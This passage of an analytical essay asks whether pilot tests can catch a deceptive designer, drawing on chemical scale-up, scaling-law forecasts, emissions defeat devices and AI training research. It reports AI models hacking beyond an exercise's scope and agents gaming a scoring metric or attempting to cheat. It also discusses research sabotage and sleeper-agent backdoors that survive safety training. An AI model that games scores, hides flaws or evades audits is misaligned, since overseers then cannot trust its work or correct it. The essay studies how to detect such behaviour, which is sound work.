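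Anthropic's pre-release audits of its models had given no warning of misconduct this severe. The audits had never included a cybersecurity exercise with mixed signals about whether it was real and no solution within its permitted scope.

### Why would it bother?

None of these incidents suggests that an AI system was trying to make a design fail. Anthropic assessed four of them and found that the models never departed from the exercises they had been given. It found no sign that they had other goals. OpenAI models also broke into another company's systems in July 2026, and CNAS's *Washington Can't Afford to Ignore AI's Warning Shot* (2026) says they were only trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test.

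People disagree about how worrying this is. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute told Scientific American, "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks." She thinks talk of AI "going rogue" hides the human decisions that made the incident possible. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, which studies scheming by AI systems, is more concerned. He points out that models from several developers have taken unauthorised routes when those seemed useful, even though the developers have billions of dollars of incentive to prevent it.

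Mitchell's argument weakens the case that an AI designer would plant a flaw, because nobody would ask it to, but it gives much less reason to think that an AI designer would report one. A system whose training rewarded passed pilots would have a reason to stay silent about anything that might cause a failure, a motive close to Arconic's. The goal of finishing its task is enough to give it that reason, and the 2026 incidents suggest that some models will go to great lengths to finish a task.

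### The sceptic's case

A sceptic could reasonably conclude that a deceptive AI designer is a remote threat. It would have to predict full-scale physics, and current systems often fail even in a simulator. It can't practise at full scale, because nobody will build a plant for that purpose. If the flaw shows up early, engineers will find it and may stop trusting the designer.

For now, the first two points are strong arguments against planted flaws, but they apply less to a designer that only keeps quiet about a problem it has noticed.

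A deceptive AI designer's risk of exposure depends on how often its honest designs fail. Suppose 1% of an AI system's designs are deceptive, and half of those fail the pilot because the flaw shows up too soon. If 80% of its honest designs also fail, which is about the rate for the best agents on *PhysDesignBench*, a failed pilot lowers the probability that the design was deceptive from 1% to 0.6%. Engineers would probably treat the design as one more bad one and ask for another.

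If only 2% of honest designs fail, a failed pilot raises the probability of deception to about 20%, which would justify a serious investigation. The sceptic's third point is therefore weak while AI designers are unreliable, but becomes stronger as they improve. The first point becomes weaker at the same time, because a better designer can probably predict more. Engineers can improve their chances of detecting deception by finding out why each design failed, instead of just rejecting it.

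### No full-scale record yet

The incidents of 2026 all involved software, so none is a case of an AI system planting a scale-dependent failure in a physical design. *PhysDesignBench* and the wind foundation project don't provide one either, but they measured whether designs met their requirements, not whether the designer had withheld anything.

This absence is weak evidence of safety. The devices on *PhysDesignBench* exist only in simulation, and the wind foundation is an approved concept that still needs detailed design and construction, so neither could have failed at full scale. Even when products had been built and sold, deceptions such as Arconic's stayed secret for more than a decade.

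The 1% in these calculations is an assumption, because there is no record of full-scale use from which to estimate how often AI designers deceive. Researchers can study sabotage more directly when the design is software, such as a method for training another AI system, because they can test it without building a plant.

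## What if the design is a method for training a larger AI?

AI systems already help design the methods and code that AI companies use to train new models. The companies try these designs on small models before paying to scale them up to a large one. A deceptive designer of such a method would be working in a field where AI systems are already very capable, and it wouldn't have to predict how steel or chemicals behave.

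*Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100% of their code* (Nolan, 2026) reported in January 2026 that some engineers at the two companies no longer wrote any code themselves. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's model Claude wrote more than 80% of its new code in May 2026, up from a few percent before February 2025. Claude also runs experiments. It made code that trains a small model run about 52 times faster, while a skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make the same code run four times faster.

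People at Anthropic still choose most of the research problems and decide which results to trust. But the company expects human review to delay development if people can't read code as fast as Claude writes it. A second copy of Claude now reads every proposed change. Anthropic estimates that this reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past failures of its claude.ai service and missed the rest, though nobody had planted them.

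### Forecasting a large model from small ones

A language model contains millions or billions of numbers, called parameters, which training adjusts to make the model better at predicting text. The loss measures how badly the model predicts. Weng (2026), in *Scaling Laws, Carefully*, explains that loss falls predictably as developers add parameters, data and computing power. This pattern is called a scaling law. Researchers fit a curve to the losses from small training runs and extend it to predict the loss of a larger one. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) calls the small runs "pilot runs".

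*How Far Can 5,500 Hours of Driving Take You?* (2026) gives a fitted curve for models that generate video:

L = 0.0596 + 0.1042 × N^(−0.2126)

L is the loss and N is the number of parameters in millions. The first term is the loss that would remain however large the model became. The second term shrinks by about 39% with each tenfold increase in N.

| Parameters | Floor | Part that shrinks | Predicted loss | Measured loss |
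|---|---|---|---|---|
| 33.8 million | 0.060 | 0.049 | 0.109 | 0.107 |
| 447.3 million | 0.060 | 0.028 | 0.088 | 0.089 |
| 9 billion | 0.060 | 0.015 | 0.075 | – |

The first two sizes are within the range the researchers trained, which ended at 1.1 billion parameters, so the close match mostly shows that the curve fits the data. The 9-billion forecast is for a model about eight times the size at the top of that range. The floor, which no run has measured directly, makes up 55% of the predicted loss for the smallest model in the table and 80% for the largest, so the forecast depends on it more as the model gets larger.

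Even so, some long forecasts have been very accurate. Marin, an open research project that began at Stanford University, published a forecast for a 25-billion-parameter model before training it. According to Marin's *About Delphi*, the forecast used 1/300 as much computing as the model and came within 0.2% of the final loss. Hall's *Marin 535B-A23B launch note* (2026) reports that a later model with 129 billion parameters came within 1% of its forecast. In particle physics, *Predict before you train* (2026) reports errors of less than 1% for five models trained with up to 113 times as much computing as any run used to fit the forecast.

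Small runs can also expose faults. Marin trained four models with between 1.6 billion and 27.7 billion parameters before it trained one with 535 billion. Huxiu's *535B大模型“直播”训练三个月* (2026), a Chinese news report, says these runs used about 1% of the final model's computing. They revealed an abnormality in the size of the training adjustments that might have made the large run break down, and the team fixed it. *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B* (Dial, 2026) reports that the large model finished its main training on 5 November 2026.

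### Honest ways for the forecast to fail

Training can become unstable in a large model even when smaller models with the same settings were stable. *Small-scale proxies for large-scale Transformer training instabilities* (2023) describes teams that had this problem. The researchers reproduced two of the instabilities in small models by raising the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the parameters. The remedies used on large models also worked on the small ones. Raising the learning rate in this way resembles loading a beam beyond its service load, a kind of test that Littlewood and Strigini thought might not be possible for software. But the researchers knew which faults to look for because large runs had already failed.

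An accurate forecast of loss may also be a poor guide to what the model can do. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found smooth, predictable improvement in only 18 of them. On the others, performance jumped suddenly, got worse, rose and fell, or followed no clear trend. Sometimes changing the text used to measure loss reversed which training data looked better.

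Better measurements solve part of this problem. Marin found that models trained with less than about 10²¹ arithmetic operations score near chance on standard tests, even while the probabilities they assign to correct answers improve smoothly. It therefore forecasts the probabilities first, then converts them into scores. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) describes a trained predictor that beat a standard curve by 44% across 66 tasks.

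Small models also need much more careful tuning than large ones. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) tried different combinations of training settings, such as the learning rate, on models with as few as 4 million parameters. They found no scaling law when they tried four combinations at each size, but got an accurate one with 256. Running this many combinations is practical because training a single model with a billion parameters takes as much compute as training 1,024 models with 34 million.

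Long extrapolations were unreliable even after careful tuning. When Lourie and colleagues fitted the curve to separate samples of runs, the results agreed near the data but spread apart farther out, mainly because the estimates of the floor varied so much. They also compared two positions for a step that keeps the model's internal numbers at a manageable size. The version that did worse in the tested range was forecast to overtake the other at larger, untested sizes if each version had its own floor, but never to catch up if both had the same floor. The choice between two designs could therefore depend on an assumption that the pilot runs could not settle. When an AI system has proposed one of the designs, a reviewer should ask for the forecast under both assumptions.

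Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, notes that many new training techniques help little or even do harm at small scale, but become more useful as computing power grows. Companies that rely on small tests may therefore reject good methods. They may also accept methods that work only at small scale, and AI researchers don't always guard against this error. *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026) describes an agent that found that blending training images reduced a small model's accuracy by 0.68 percentage points. On a model about four times larger, blending raised accuracy by 0.77 points. The images had also changed, so size may not explain the reversal. But the agent carried its old settings over without comment, and rechecked them only when a person prompted it to.

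### When Claude designed the training method

Anthropic has tried an AI-designed training method at pilot scale and at near full scale. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 looked for ways to train a strong model using only the guidance of a weaker one. A score of 0 meant the strong model did no better than its weak teacher, and 1 meant it did as well as it possibly could. Two human researchers reached 0.23 in seven days. After five more days, the Claude agents reached 0.97.

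The stronger of the small models in those experiments had about 4 billion parameters. When Anthropic tried the best method on Claude Sonnet 4, using the systems that train its products, it found no statistically significant improvement. Anthropic cautions that it tried only one idea, with a simple scoring method. But it also says the agents tend to exploit opportunities peculiar to the models and data they are given, which is how a test-optimised design arises. The method had already weakened on the small models when applied to tasks the agents hadn't worked on, scoring 0.94 on mathematics but only 0.47 on coding. The second-best method made coding performance worse.

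Some of the agents also gamed the scoring. One noticed that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually right and told the strong model to choose it without consulting the teacher. Anthropic detected these entries and disqualified them.

Results from August 2026 were better. Anthropic had Claude look for training methods that would reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception. The best methods also worked on tests that Claude had not seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. In a separate trial, Claude Sonnet 5 spent 60 hours working on an early version of Opus 4.8, a stronger model. Sonnet 5 closed 65% of the gap to a perfect safety score, while the version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic released closed 72%.

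This is fairly good evidence that AI-designed methods can survive a modest increase in scale, but weaker evidence that the designers were honest. A monitoring program found attempts to cheat in 39 of about 1,600 transcripts. Anthropic thinks the program caught most attempts, because Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal them in its written reasoning, but warns that future models might not.

### Can auditors recognise sabotaged research?

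Reviewers could look for sabotage directly by reading the code. Auditing Sabotage Bench, published in April 2026, tests how well auditors do this. Auditors receive code from nine existing AI safety papers, along with subtly sabotaged versions, and must identify which code was sabotaged. Human auditors did quite poorly, according to *Detecting Research Sabotage with Debate & Slopvestigators* (Yudelson, Oza and colleagues, 2026).

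Yudelson and colleagues tried to improve AI auditors' performance on the same test. They first tried debate, in which AI systems argue the case in front of an AI judge, but found little or no benefit over a judge working alone. They then ran many agents in parallel, each investigating one narrowly defined way the research might have been sabotaged. This raised the AUROC by about 0.09, which was within the noise.

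AUROC stands for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". It is the probability that an auditor gives a randomly chosen sabotaged project a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen honest one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. With nine honest projects and nine sabotaged ones there would be 81 pairs, so a gain of 0.09 would mean putting about seven more pairs in the right order, which could happen through a few lucky guesses.

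An auditor with a fairly good AUROC can still raise mostly false alarms. Suppose an auditor flags 80% of sabotaged projects and 20% of honest ones, which would correspond to an AUROC of roughly 0.88. If 10 projects in 1,000 are sabotaged, the auditor flags 8 of them and 198 honest ones, so only about 4% of the flagged projects are sabotaged. A company could still use this auditor to decide which projects to repeat independently, but it would have to repeat about 200 projects to catch 8 sabotaged ones.

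Yudelson and colleagues point out that one sabotaged paper might do little harm, while repeated sabotage could gradually distort a whole field's conclusions. Unlike an explosion, this distortion might not prompt anyone to go back and check.

### Sleeper agents

If a training method did produce a model with a hidden flaw, later safety training might not remove it. The best-known evidence is *Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 paper by Hubinger and colleagues, who trained language models to behave normally until a particular trigger appeared, and then to behave harmfully. According to *Security Concerns for Large Language Models*, a 2025 survey, the hidden behaviour could survive several standard kinds of safety training. One of these was adversarial training, in which developers search for inputs that cause bad behaviour and train the model to respond to them properly. In some cases this taught the models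 to recognise their trigger more precisely, so they looked safer than they were.

The researchers put the behaviour there on purpose, so the experiment does not measure how often it would arise by accident or how readily an AI designer would plant it. It shows that passing a safety test after safety training is weak evidence against a dormant flaw. Later work has found deception that nobody deliberately trained in. The same survey cites tests by Apollo Research in which an early version of Claude Opus 4 sometimes persisted in a deception when questioned about it. The training methods that Claude found in August 2026 reduced deception on the available tests, but a model that deceived only in response to a trigger missing from those tests could have scored the same.

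An accurate forecast of loss doesn't protect against hidden behaviour either, because loss is an average over a huge amount of text. Suppose a model's average loss is 2, and a hidden behaviour adds 5 to the loss on one word in a million. The average rises by 0.000005. Marin's best forecast had an error of 0.2%, which for this model would be 0.004, or 800 times that rise.

### Easier to repeat than a chemical plant

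In other ways, an AI model is far easier to investigate than a chemical plant. Researchers can save a copy of a model, restore it and change one condition at a time, as Järviniemi and colleagues did when they replayed the cybersecurity incident, whereas nobody could run T2's batch 175 again with the cooling repaired. Researchers can also repeat a training run if it is small enough. Marin publishes models from several stages of training and repeats some runs with different random starting points, so outsiders can check whether a result was a fluke.

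A company can even test the full-scale model before anyone uses it. A chemical firm can't test a full-scale plant without running it, which could cause an explosion. Testing a finished model is usually safer, though the incidents of 2026 happened during tests.

But the chemical engineer has better theory. Frank-Kamenetskii's formula follows from how heat moves through a solid, so an engineer knows before any test that the danger grows with the square of the radius. The 0.2126 in the video-model formula came from fitting a curve to results. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* warns that changing the data or the training method can alter the curve itself, and the design here is a new training method. No conservation law limits what a model might do in an untested situation.

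Another difference from a reactor is that a large model may recognise when it is being tested. A small model may not be capable of this. If a training method teaches models to behave well only when they notice a test, researchers can't discover the problem by repeatedly testing a small model that never notices tests. They would therefore have to measure whether small models can recognise tests, as well as how they behave during them.

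## Which small-scale tests still work against a deceptive designer?

A small test can still catch a deliberate flaw if the designer can't predict or control the test. It can also catch one by reproducing the full-scale condition that triggers the flaw, and then it hardly matters what the designer knows. For example, a mixture that goes into thermal runaway in a large tank because its heat can't escape will also do so in a well-insulated cup.

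### Taking control of the test

Arconic, Kingspan and Celotex largely chose what the laboratories burned, and some carmakers have had similar control over what was tested. *Compliance Evidence in the Automotive Supply Chain* (2026) reports that in January 2024 Japan's transport ministry revoked its approval of three Daihatsu models because of modified test vehicles. Three days later, Toyota Industries disclosed that the horsepower figures for three of its diesel engines came from tests with software that production engines did not use. All thirteen failures in the review came to light through regulators, customers, accidents or the companies themselves, and none through the supply chain's own routine checks. That is a poor record for routine checks, even though a review of failures leaves out the problems they caught early.

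A stricter procedure starts by freezing the design. The designer hands over a complete set of drawings and instructions, and any later change means starting the tests again. This prevents the designer from adjusting the design after learning what the tests are.

People with no connection to the designer then build the test article from those documents, so the designer can't supply a specially prepared specimen. The builders may also find gaps in the documents. If they have to ask the designer how to finish a part, the instructions have left out something the full-scale plant will need.

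The builders also buy their own materials, preferably from the suppliers the full-scale plant will use. KiOR's demonstration unit ran on a catalyst the company did not plan to use in its commercial plants, and Kingspan passed a fire test with a foam it never sold. An independent buyer would probably have noticed both differences.

The testers choose the test conditions, some of them at random, only after the designer has handed over the design. Engineers should still pick some conditions by judgement, because they know which ones are likely to change at full scale. But they have habits, and an AI system that has read thousands of test reports may guess what they will pick. For the same reason, a second copy of the AI designer shouldn't choose the conditions.

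For chemical processes, the testers could draw from a list of 29 standard upsets that the European Commission reproduces, which includes loss of power, steps carried out in the wrong order, and a change of catalyst supplier. Suppose that one of the 29 triggers a flaw, and the testers can try only five. If they announce the five in advance, a deceptive designer can make sure that the trigger isn't among them. If they draw the five at random after the design is frozen, they have about a 17% chance (5 in 29) of including it. That is low for a single design, but a designer who took this risk with ten designs would have an 85% chance of being caught at least once.

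None of this helps if the flaw depends on size alone, because independent builders who make an honest small copy will find no flaw in it, just as the designer's own small-scale test found none.

### Keeping the heat in

An adiabatic calorimeter lets almost no heat escape from a small sample, so the sample behaves thermally like the middle of a very large vessel.

After the T2 explosion, the U.S. Chemical Safety Board ran 12 tests based on the firm's recipe, using devices that lose little heat. For the first six, it used a small cell open to a larger protective vessel, because the reaction might destroy the equipment. These tests revealed two bursts of heat, the second larger than the first. But some liquid evaporated, which cooled the mixture, so the investigators couldn't see how far the runaway reaction would go.

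For the other six tests, the Board used a 116-millilitre cell whose stirring was closer to that of T2's reactor. Two tests with this cell open gave much the same results as before. When the Board sealed the cell and tested the full recipe, a second, more violent reaction began above 390°F (199°C) and burst the cell both times. The temperature rose at up to about 1,300°C a minute. The Board also ran two tests with just the sodium and the solvent, without the third main ingredient. One cell leaked, but the other burst, which suggested that the sodium and the solvent were reacting with each other.

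The cell held about 1/80,000 as much as T2's reactor and was much smaller than the flask in which T2's chemist had developed the process. The cell revealed more than the flask did because it kept its heat in.

The results also showed that a safety disc set to burst at 75 pounds per square inch, instead of the 400 that T2 chose, might have saved the reactor. The liquid would have boiled off earlier and carried the heat away. The Board calculated that no pressure-relief device could have controlled the pressure once the second reaction began.

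Knowing about this test in advance would not have helped a deceptive designer much. The flaw was in the recipe, so any faithful sample would have shown it, provided the testers chose the right conditions. The mixture peaked at about 360°C in the open version of the larger cell and at 475°C and 661°C in the sealed one, so anyone who had stopped after the open tests would have underestimated the danger. The investigators knew that a reactor had exploded, whereas someone testing the recipe beforehand would have had to think of both a cooling failure and a closed vessel.

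Engineers judge this kind of test by the temperature at which the heating starts and how quickly it speeds up. They can't treat it as pass or fail, because almost any mixture that gives off heat will keep warming itself if none of the heat escapes. They also correct for the heat that the cell absorbs. If the cell takes up a tenth as much heat per degree as the sample, a reaction that would warm the sample by 220 degrees if it lost no heat to the cell will warm it by only 200.

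The measurements are useful for solids too. In the earlier example of self-heating balls, tests of the smaller balls gave little sign that a larger one would ignite. A calorimeter could measure how fast a few grams of the material produce heat at each temperature. An engineer could then put those measurements and the material's thermal conductivity into Frank-Kamenetskii's formula to calculate the critical radius without building any balls.

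### Making soil heavier

Small models of slopes and embankments can be misleading because soil behaves differently depending on how hard the weight above presses on it. A small clay slope may stand at an angle at which a large one would collapse.

Geotechnical engineers, who work with soil and rock, spin small models in a large centrifuge to reproduce the pressures in the full-size structure. Suppose an embankment will be 10 metres high and its soil has a density of 2,000 kilograms per cubic metre. The pressure at the base is density times gravity times height, or 2,000 × 9.8 × 10 = 196,000 pascals. A 1:50 model is only 20 centimetres high, so the pressure at its base is 3,920 pascals. At 50 times normal gravity, that rises to 196,000 pascals, and the pressure matches the full-size embankment's at every corresponding depth. A slope too weak for its full height should therefore fail in the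 model.

Different processes speed up by different amounts in the model. Water draining from the soil has 1/50 as far to travel, and drainage time depends on the square of the distance, so the model drains 50² = 2,500 times faster. About 35 hours in the centrifuge can therefore represent ten years of drainage. But an earthquake in the model has to run only 50 times faster than a real one, so the water would drain 50 times too fast relative to the shaking.

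Researchers often correct this by replacing the water with a liquid 50 times as viscous. Ship modellers can't make a similar correction, because they would need a liquid far thinner than water. But the thicker liquid doesn't speed up chemical decay or the slow creep of some soils, so the test could miss a flaw that depends on either.

Each test can reveal only certain failures, such as runaway reactions in a calorimeter or weak slopes in a centrifuge, so testers still have to work out which full-scale conditions matter. Some of those conditions, such as 30 years of build-up in a condenser, may have no good small-scale substitute.

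### Changing the standard test slightly

If a design behaves well only under the exact conditions of a test, testers can expose it by changing those conditions a little. Computer scientists have developed this idea most fully for what they call software doping, in which a manufacturer deliberately hides a function that works against the interests of the software's users or of society. Biewer (2023), in *Software Doping*, describes an ordinary bug as a breach of trust in the manufacturer's competence and doping as a breach of trust in its benevolence, which is the kind of trust involved in the honest-designer assumption.

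D'Argenio, Barthe and colleagues (2017), in *Is your software on dope?*, proposed several formal definitions of a "clean" program. A simple version requires the program to treat equivalent inputs alike. Biewer, D'Argenio and Hermanns (2019), in *Doping Tests for Cyber-Physical Systems*, give the example of a printer that violates this by rejecting a compatible ink cartridge because another company made it. But this version covers only an agreed set of standard inputs. *Facets of Software Doping* (2018) points out that software like Volkswagen's counts as clean if the official laboratory test is the only standard input.

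Robust cleanness extends the requirement to inputs near the standard ones. It needs a way to measure the distance between two inputs, d_in, and between two outputs, d_out, with a limit for each, κ_in and κ_out. In the simplest case, where the same input always gives the same output, a program P is robustly clean if the following holds for every standard input i and every other input i′:

if d_in(i, i′) ≤ κ_in, then d_out(P(i), P(i′)) ≤ κ_out

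If an input is close to the standard test input, its output must be close to the standard result. If the same input can give several outputs, each possible output from either the standard input or the nearby one must be close to some possible output from the other.

Biewer gives the example of a diesel car that emits 80 milligrams of nitrogen oxides per kilometre on the official test, but 240 when someone drives the same test 5 km/h slower. Suppose the input limit is 15 km/h and the output limit is 100 mg/km. The speed change of 5 km/h is within the limit, but the emissions change of 160 mg/km is not, so the car fails. With an output limit of 180 mg/km, the same car would pass. The choice of limits can therefore decide the result, so the manufacturer shouldn't be the only one to set them.

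### Results on real cars

Biewer and colleagues tried this on a diesel Nissan NV200 Evalia, with an input limit of 15 km/h and an output limit of 180 mg/km. The output limit was generous, since the car's legal limit for nitrogen oxides was 80 mg/km. They put the car on rollers and drove the New European Driving Cycle, then Europe's official test, which follows a fixed pattern of speeds for just under 20 minutes. The car emitted 180 mg/km of nitrogen oxides.

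When the testers made the driver accelerate harder at four points, emissions rose only to 204 mg/km. They then varied the official speeds in a gentle wave, up to 5 km/h faster or slower, and emissions rose to 584 mg/km, more than twice the increase that their limit allowed. The car emitted slightly less carbon dioxide per kilometre than on the standard drive, so it probably hadn't burned more fuel.

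*Conformance Relations and Hyperproperties for Doping Detection in Time and Space* (2020) reports further tests on the same model. The researchers reordered parts of the official cycle, drove the whole cycle twice in a row, and repeated the wave. They ran each test twice. On the standard cycle, the car averaged 182 mg/km.

| Drive | Nitrogen oxides (mg/km) | Above standard cycle (mg/km) | Largest speed difference | Verdict |
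|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reordered, run 1 | 392 | 210 | 3 or 16 km/h | Depends on the rule |
| Reordered, run 2 | 316 | 134 | 3 km/h | Pass |
| Doubled, run 1, second half | 382 | 200 | Under 15 km/h | Fail |
| Doubled, run 2, second half | 408 | 226 | 25 km/h | Does not count |
| Wave, run 1 | 483 | 301 | 18 km/h | Does not count |
| Wave, run 2 | 632 | 450 | 13 km/h | Fail |

All six results are at least 70% above the standard result, but the verdicts vary because human drivers make mistakes. A drive counts only if its speeds stay within 15 km/h of the speeds it is compared with. The first reordered drive met this limit under a rule that allowed any reordering of the official speeds (the largest difference was 3 km/h), but exceeded it under a rule that allowed only the planned reordering (16 km/h).

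Even a clear failure does not show that anyone planned it. The exhaust-cleaning system regenerates itself at times an outsider can't predict, and the second half of the doubled drive began with a warm engine. Either could have changed the emissions without any cheating. A large jump in emissions is still a good reason to investigate, much as the road tests were in the Volkswagen case.

Biewer and colleagues proved that a robustly clean system will pass every test their method generates, but a system that passes them all may still not be clean. One reason is that a tester sees only one run at a time, while the definition of robust cleanness covers everything the system could have done.

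In the later paper *Software Doping Analysis for Human Oversight* (2023), Biewer, Baum and colleagues used a search program to look for the worst variation. They didn't trust manufacturers' simulations, so they recorded two Audi A6 diesels on the road and used the recordings to predict emissions at each speed and acceleration. For the 2020 car, the search found a variation that raised predicted emissions from 86 to 182 mg/km, an increase of 96 mg/km, slightly above the 88 mg/km they allowed. For the 2021 car, the largest rise found in 100 runs of the search was from 9 to 11 mg/km.

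These are predictions, because the researchers had not yet driven either variation on rollers. The method could also miss a flaw whose trigger never occurred during the recorded trips, because the researchers would then be searching for the worst case in a model of the car's ordinary behaviour.

*Defeat Devices in AI Systems* (2026) proposes a similar check for AI models. Testers would vary a model's inputs in ways related to a suspected trigger and look for a sudden change in behaviour. Unrelated variations should make little difference. The proposal draws on thirty documented cases, but the paper includes no experiments that validate the procedure.

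Robust cleanness applies only to conditions close to those of the standard test, which is its main weakness for physical designs. A plant with 1,000 times the volume of its pilot is far outside that range. Changing the pilot's temperature or feed rate slightly may expose a design that depends on those exact settings, but it is unlikely to expose a flaw that depends on size.

### Nearly ten million combinations

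Randomly varying a test works well against some hidden flaws. Biewer wrote a simplified simulation of emissions software that recognised the official test the way Volkswagen's early software did. Random speed changes of up to 15 km/h exposed it almost every time. The software had a noticeable chance of passing only when he limited the changes to 4 km/h or less.

The simulated car was easy to catch because it behaved well only under conditions close to those of the official test, and almost any departure from them triggered its bad behavior. A flaw that takes effect only under one particular combination of conditions is much harder to find.

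If a plant has ten variables, such as temperature, pressure and feed rate, testing every combination at five levels each would take 5¹⁰ = 9,765,625 pilot runs. At one run a day, that is almost 27,000 years.

The table shows the chance that random tests will include a trigger that requires some of the variables to each be at a particular level.

| Variables the trigger depends on | Share of combinations | Found by 30 random tests | Found by 300 random tests |
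|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 99.9% | Nearly 100% |
| 2 | 4% | 71% | Nearly 100% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 21% | 91% |
| 4 | 0.16% | 5% | 38% |
| 5 | 0.032% | 1% | 9% |
| 10 | 0.00001% | 0.0003% | 0.003% |

Testers can do better than random selection by choosing tests so that every combination of levels for any two variables appears in at least one test. Ten variables with five levels each form 45 pairs, and each pair has 25 combinations of levels, which makes 1,125 in all. A single test covers 45 of these, so testers need at least 25 tests, and a few dozen are enough in practice. These tests are certain to include any trigger that depends on only two variables, whereas 30 random tests would miss such a trigger 29% of the time. Covering every combination of levels for any three variables takes at least 125 tests, and in practice a few hundred.

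That certainty applies only to the variables and levels on the testers' list. If the trigger is a temperature between two of the five levels, or a variable that nobody listed, the tests may miss it. A designer could also study a published set of tests, so the testers should not use the same one every time. They can shuffle the variables and levels at random after the design is frozen, which changes the individual tests but still covers every pair.

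The calculation is also a reason not to worry too much about extremely narrow triggers. If a single plant moved to a random combination every day, a trigger that depended on all ten variables would come up about once in 27,000 years. Such a trigger would be much more dangerous if millions of copies of the design were in use, or if someone could create the conditions on purpose.

Running more random tests at pilot scale can't reveal a flaw triggered by a condition that arises only at full scale, but one well-chosen test in a calorimeter or centrifuge might reproduce that condition and expose the flaw. If no small test can reproduce the condition, engineers can still try to keep the full-scale plant from entering it.

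## Can the full-scale plant be kept within what was tested?

Engineers don't have to test every condition if they can stop the untested ones from arising. If a firm has tested a reactor only up to 150°C, for example, it can fit a controller that shuts the reactor down at 145°C. A flaw that takes effect at 200°C then does no harm, even if nobody knows about it, as long as the shutdown works.

Keeping the plant within its tested range is attractive when the designer may be deceptive, because nobody has to guess the trigger. But managers may choose to exceed that range, as Synthron's did when they made a batch 12% larger than usual, or equipment may break, as T2's cooling did. A plant can also stay within each individual limit and still run at an untested combination of conditions. For example, if the pilot ran hot only at low pressure and cool only at high pressure, nobody has tested the process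 hot at high pressure. A safer rule is to allow only the recipes that the pilot completed, but then the firm can't adapt to a missing ingredient or an unusual order without more tests.

Size is the hardest condition to exclude, because the full-scale plant has to produce more than the pilot did.

### Many small reactors instead of one large one

Numbering up means running many copies of the tested unit instead of building a larger one. A baker with a good recipe for two loaves could make a thousand by mixing 500 separate batches.

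Chemists do this with microreactors, which have very narrow channels. Microreactors suit reactions driven by light, because the mixture usually absorbs the light within a few millimetres, so a wider vessel would be mostly dark. *Dawn of a new era in industrial photochemistry* (Kayahan, Jacobs and colleagues, 2020) describes a setup with ten capillary tubes, each 0.8 millimetres wide and 11.5 metres long, coiled around glass columns with lamps inside. A single pump fed all ten tubes. The setup used 30% less energy than a batch reactor and needed no cooling.

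Narrow tubes also lose heat easily. A tube 0.8 millimetres wide has about 5,000 square metres of wall for each cubic metre of contents. A tank as tall as it is wide, with the same capacity as T2's reactor, would have about 1.8 square metres of side wall. Adding tubes doesn't change the ratio, so a flaw that depends on vessel size never takes effect.

The number of tubes can be very large. Each capillary held 5 millilitres, and the mixture took five minutes to pass through, so each could handle 1.44 litres a day. If operators filled and emptied a tank the size of T2's every two days, it would handle about 4,600 litres a day. Matching that would take about 3,200 such capillaries. *A Brief Introduction to Chemical Reaction Optimization* likewise describes numbering up as using hundreds to thousands of reactors. According to the paper, the method reproduces laboratory conditions exactly and greatly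 shortens scale-up, but requires high investment and many control devices.

### What a test of one unit leaves out

A plant with 3,200 tested units is still an untested plant, because the units share equipment and affect one another.

Parallel units usually share a feed, which may not divide evenly. A unit that gets half its share of the flow holds the mixture for twice as long, so it operates outside the tested range even though its dimensions are right. Al-Rawashdeh, Yu and colleagues (2012), in *Numbered-up gas-liquid micro/milli channels reactor with modular flow distributor*, kept the differences in flow below 10% in a reactor with eight channels. They explain that microreactors for gases and liquids had mostly stayed in the laboratory because distributing the flow evenly was so complicated and expensive.

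Units can also block. If one unit in 1,000 blocks, the total flow falls by at most 0.1%, which a meter on the main pipe would probably not detect, but the mixture trapped in that unit stays there far longer than in any test. *Uniform Fluid Distribution and Blockage Diagnosis in Externally Parallelized Microreactors* aims to identify the blocked unit without a sensor in every unit.

Shared cooling can fail for every unit at once. Closely packed units may also warm one another, like the stored battery cells that He and colleagues simulated. The owner should therefore test a full rack of units as well as a single one.

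Running time is a further problem, because identical units that start on the same day age together. If a random fault disables 1% of units a year, a plant with 1,000 units loses about ten a year. But if every unit has a flaw that takes effect after 20,000 hours, they will all fail at about the same time, in the third year. A one-year pilot would not have revealed the flaw. The owner can get some warning by starting a few units six months before the rest and running them under the same conditions. A flaw that depends on running time should appear in those units first, leaving six months to deal with it.

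### The price of staying small

O'Reilly's rule of thumb is that a demonstration plant with 1% of a full-scale plant's capacity costs 10% as much, so a hundred of them would cost ten times as much as one full-scale plant.

A compromise is to enlarge the unit somewhat and then copy it. Dong, Wen and colleagues (2021) conclude in *Scale-up of micro- and milli-reactors* that combining approaches can reach the scales that drug and fine-chemical makers need. The table shows the trade-off for stirred tanks, assuming that cost grows with the square root of capacity, which fits O'Reilly's rule.

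| Number of units | Volume of each, relative to the tested unit | Total cost, relative to one large plant | Heat per square metre of wall, relative to the tested unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 10 | 1 |
| 25 | 4 | 5 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 10 | 3.2 | 2.2 |
| 4 | 25 | 2 | 2.9 |
| 1 | 100 | 1 | 4.6 |

A hundred copies are hard to justify on capital cost alone. If one large plant costs C, the copies cost 9C more, while a failure of the large plant wastes only C. Justifying the copies requires counting the harm that a failure would do to people, or the savings from making the units in bulk, which the rule of thumb ignores.

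Chemists may also change other things while they add units. Kayahan and colleagues describe a group that connected three reactors in series but used wider tubes and a solution four times as concentrated. The group got similar yields at each step by adjusting how long the mixture stayed in the reactor. Still, each change took the design further from the unit the group first tested.

### Resetting a chip before it outruns its tests

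Computer chip companies often buy parts of their designs from outsiders and outsource manufacturing. Some researchers have therefore developed defences that assume the designer or manufacturer is hostile.

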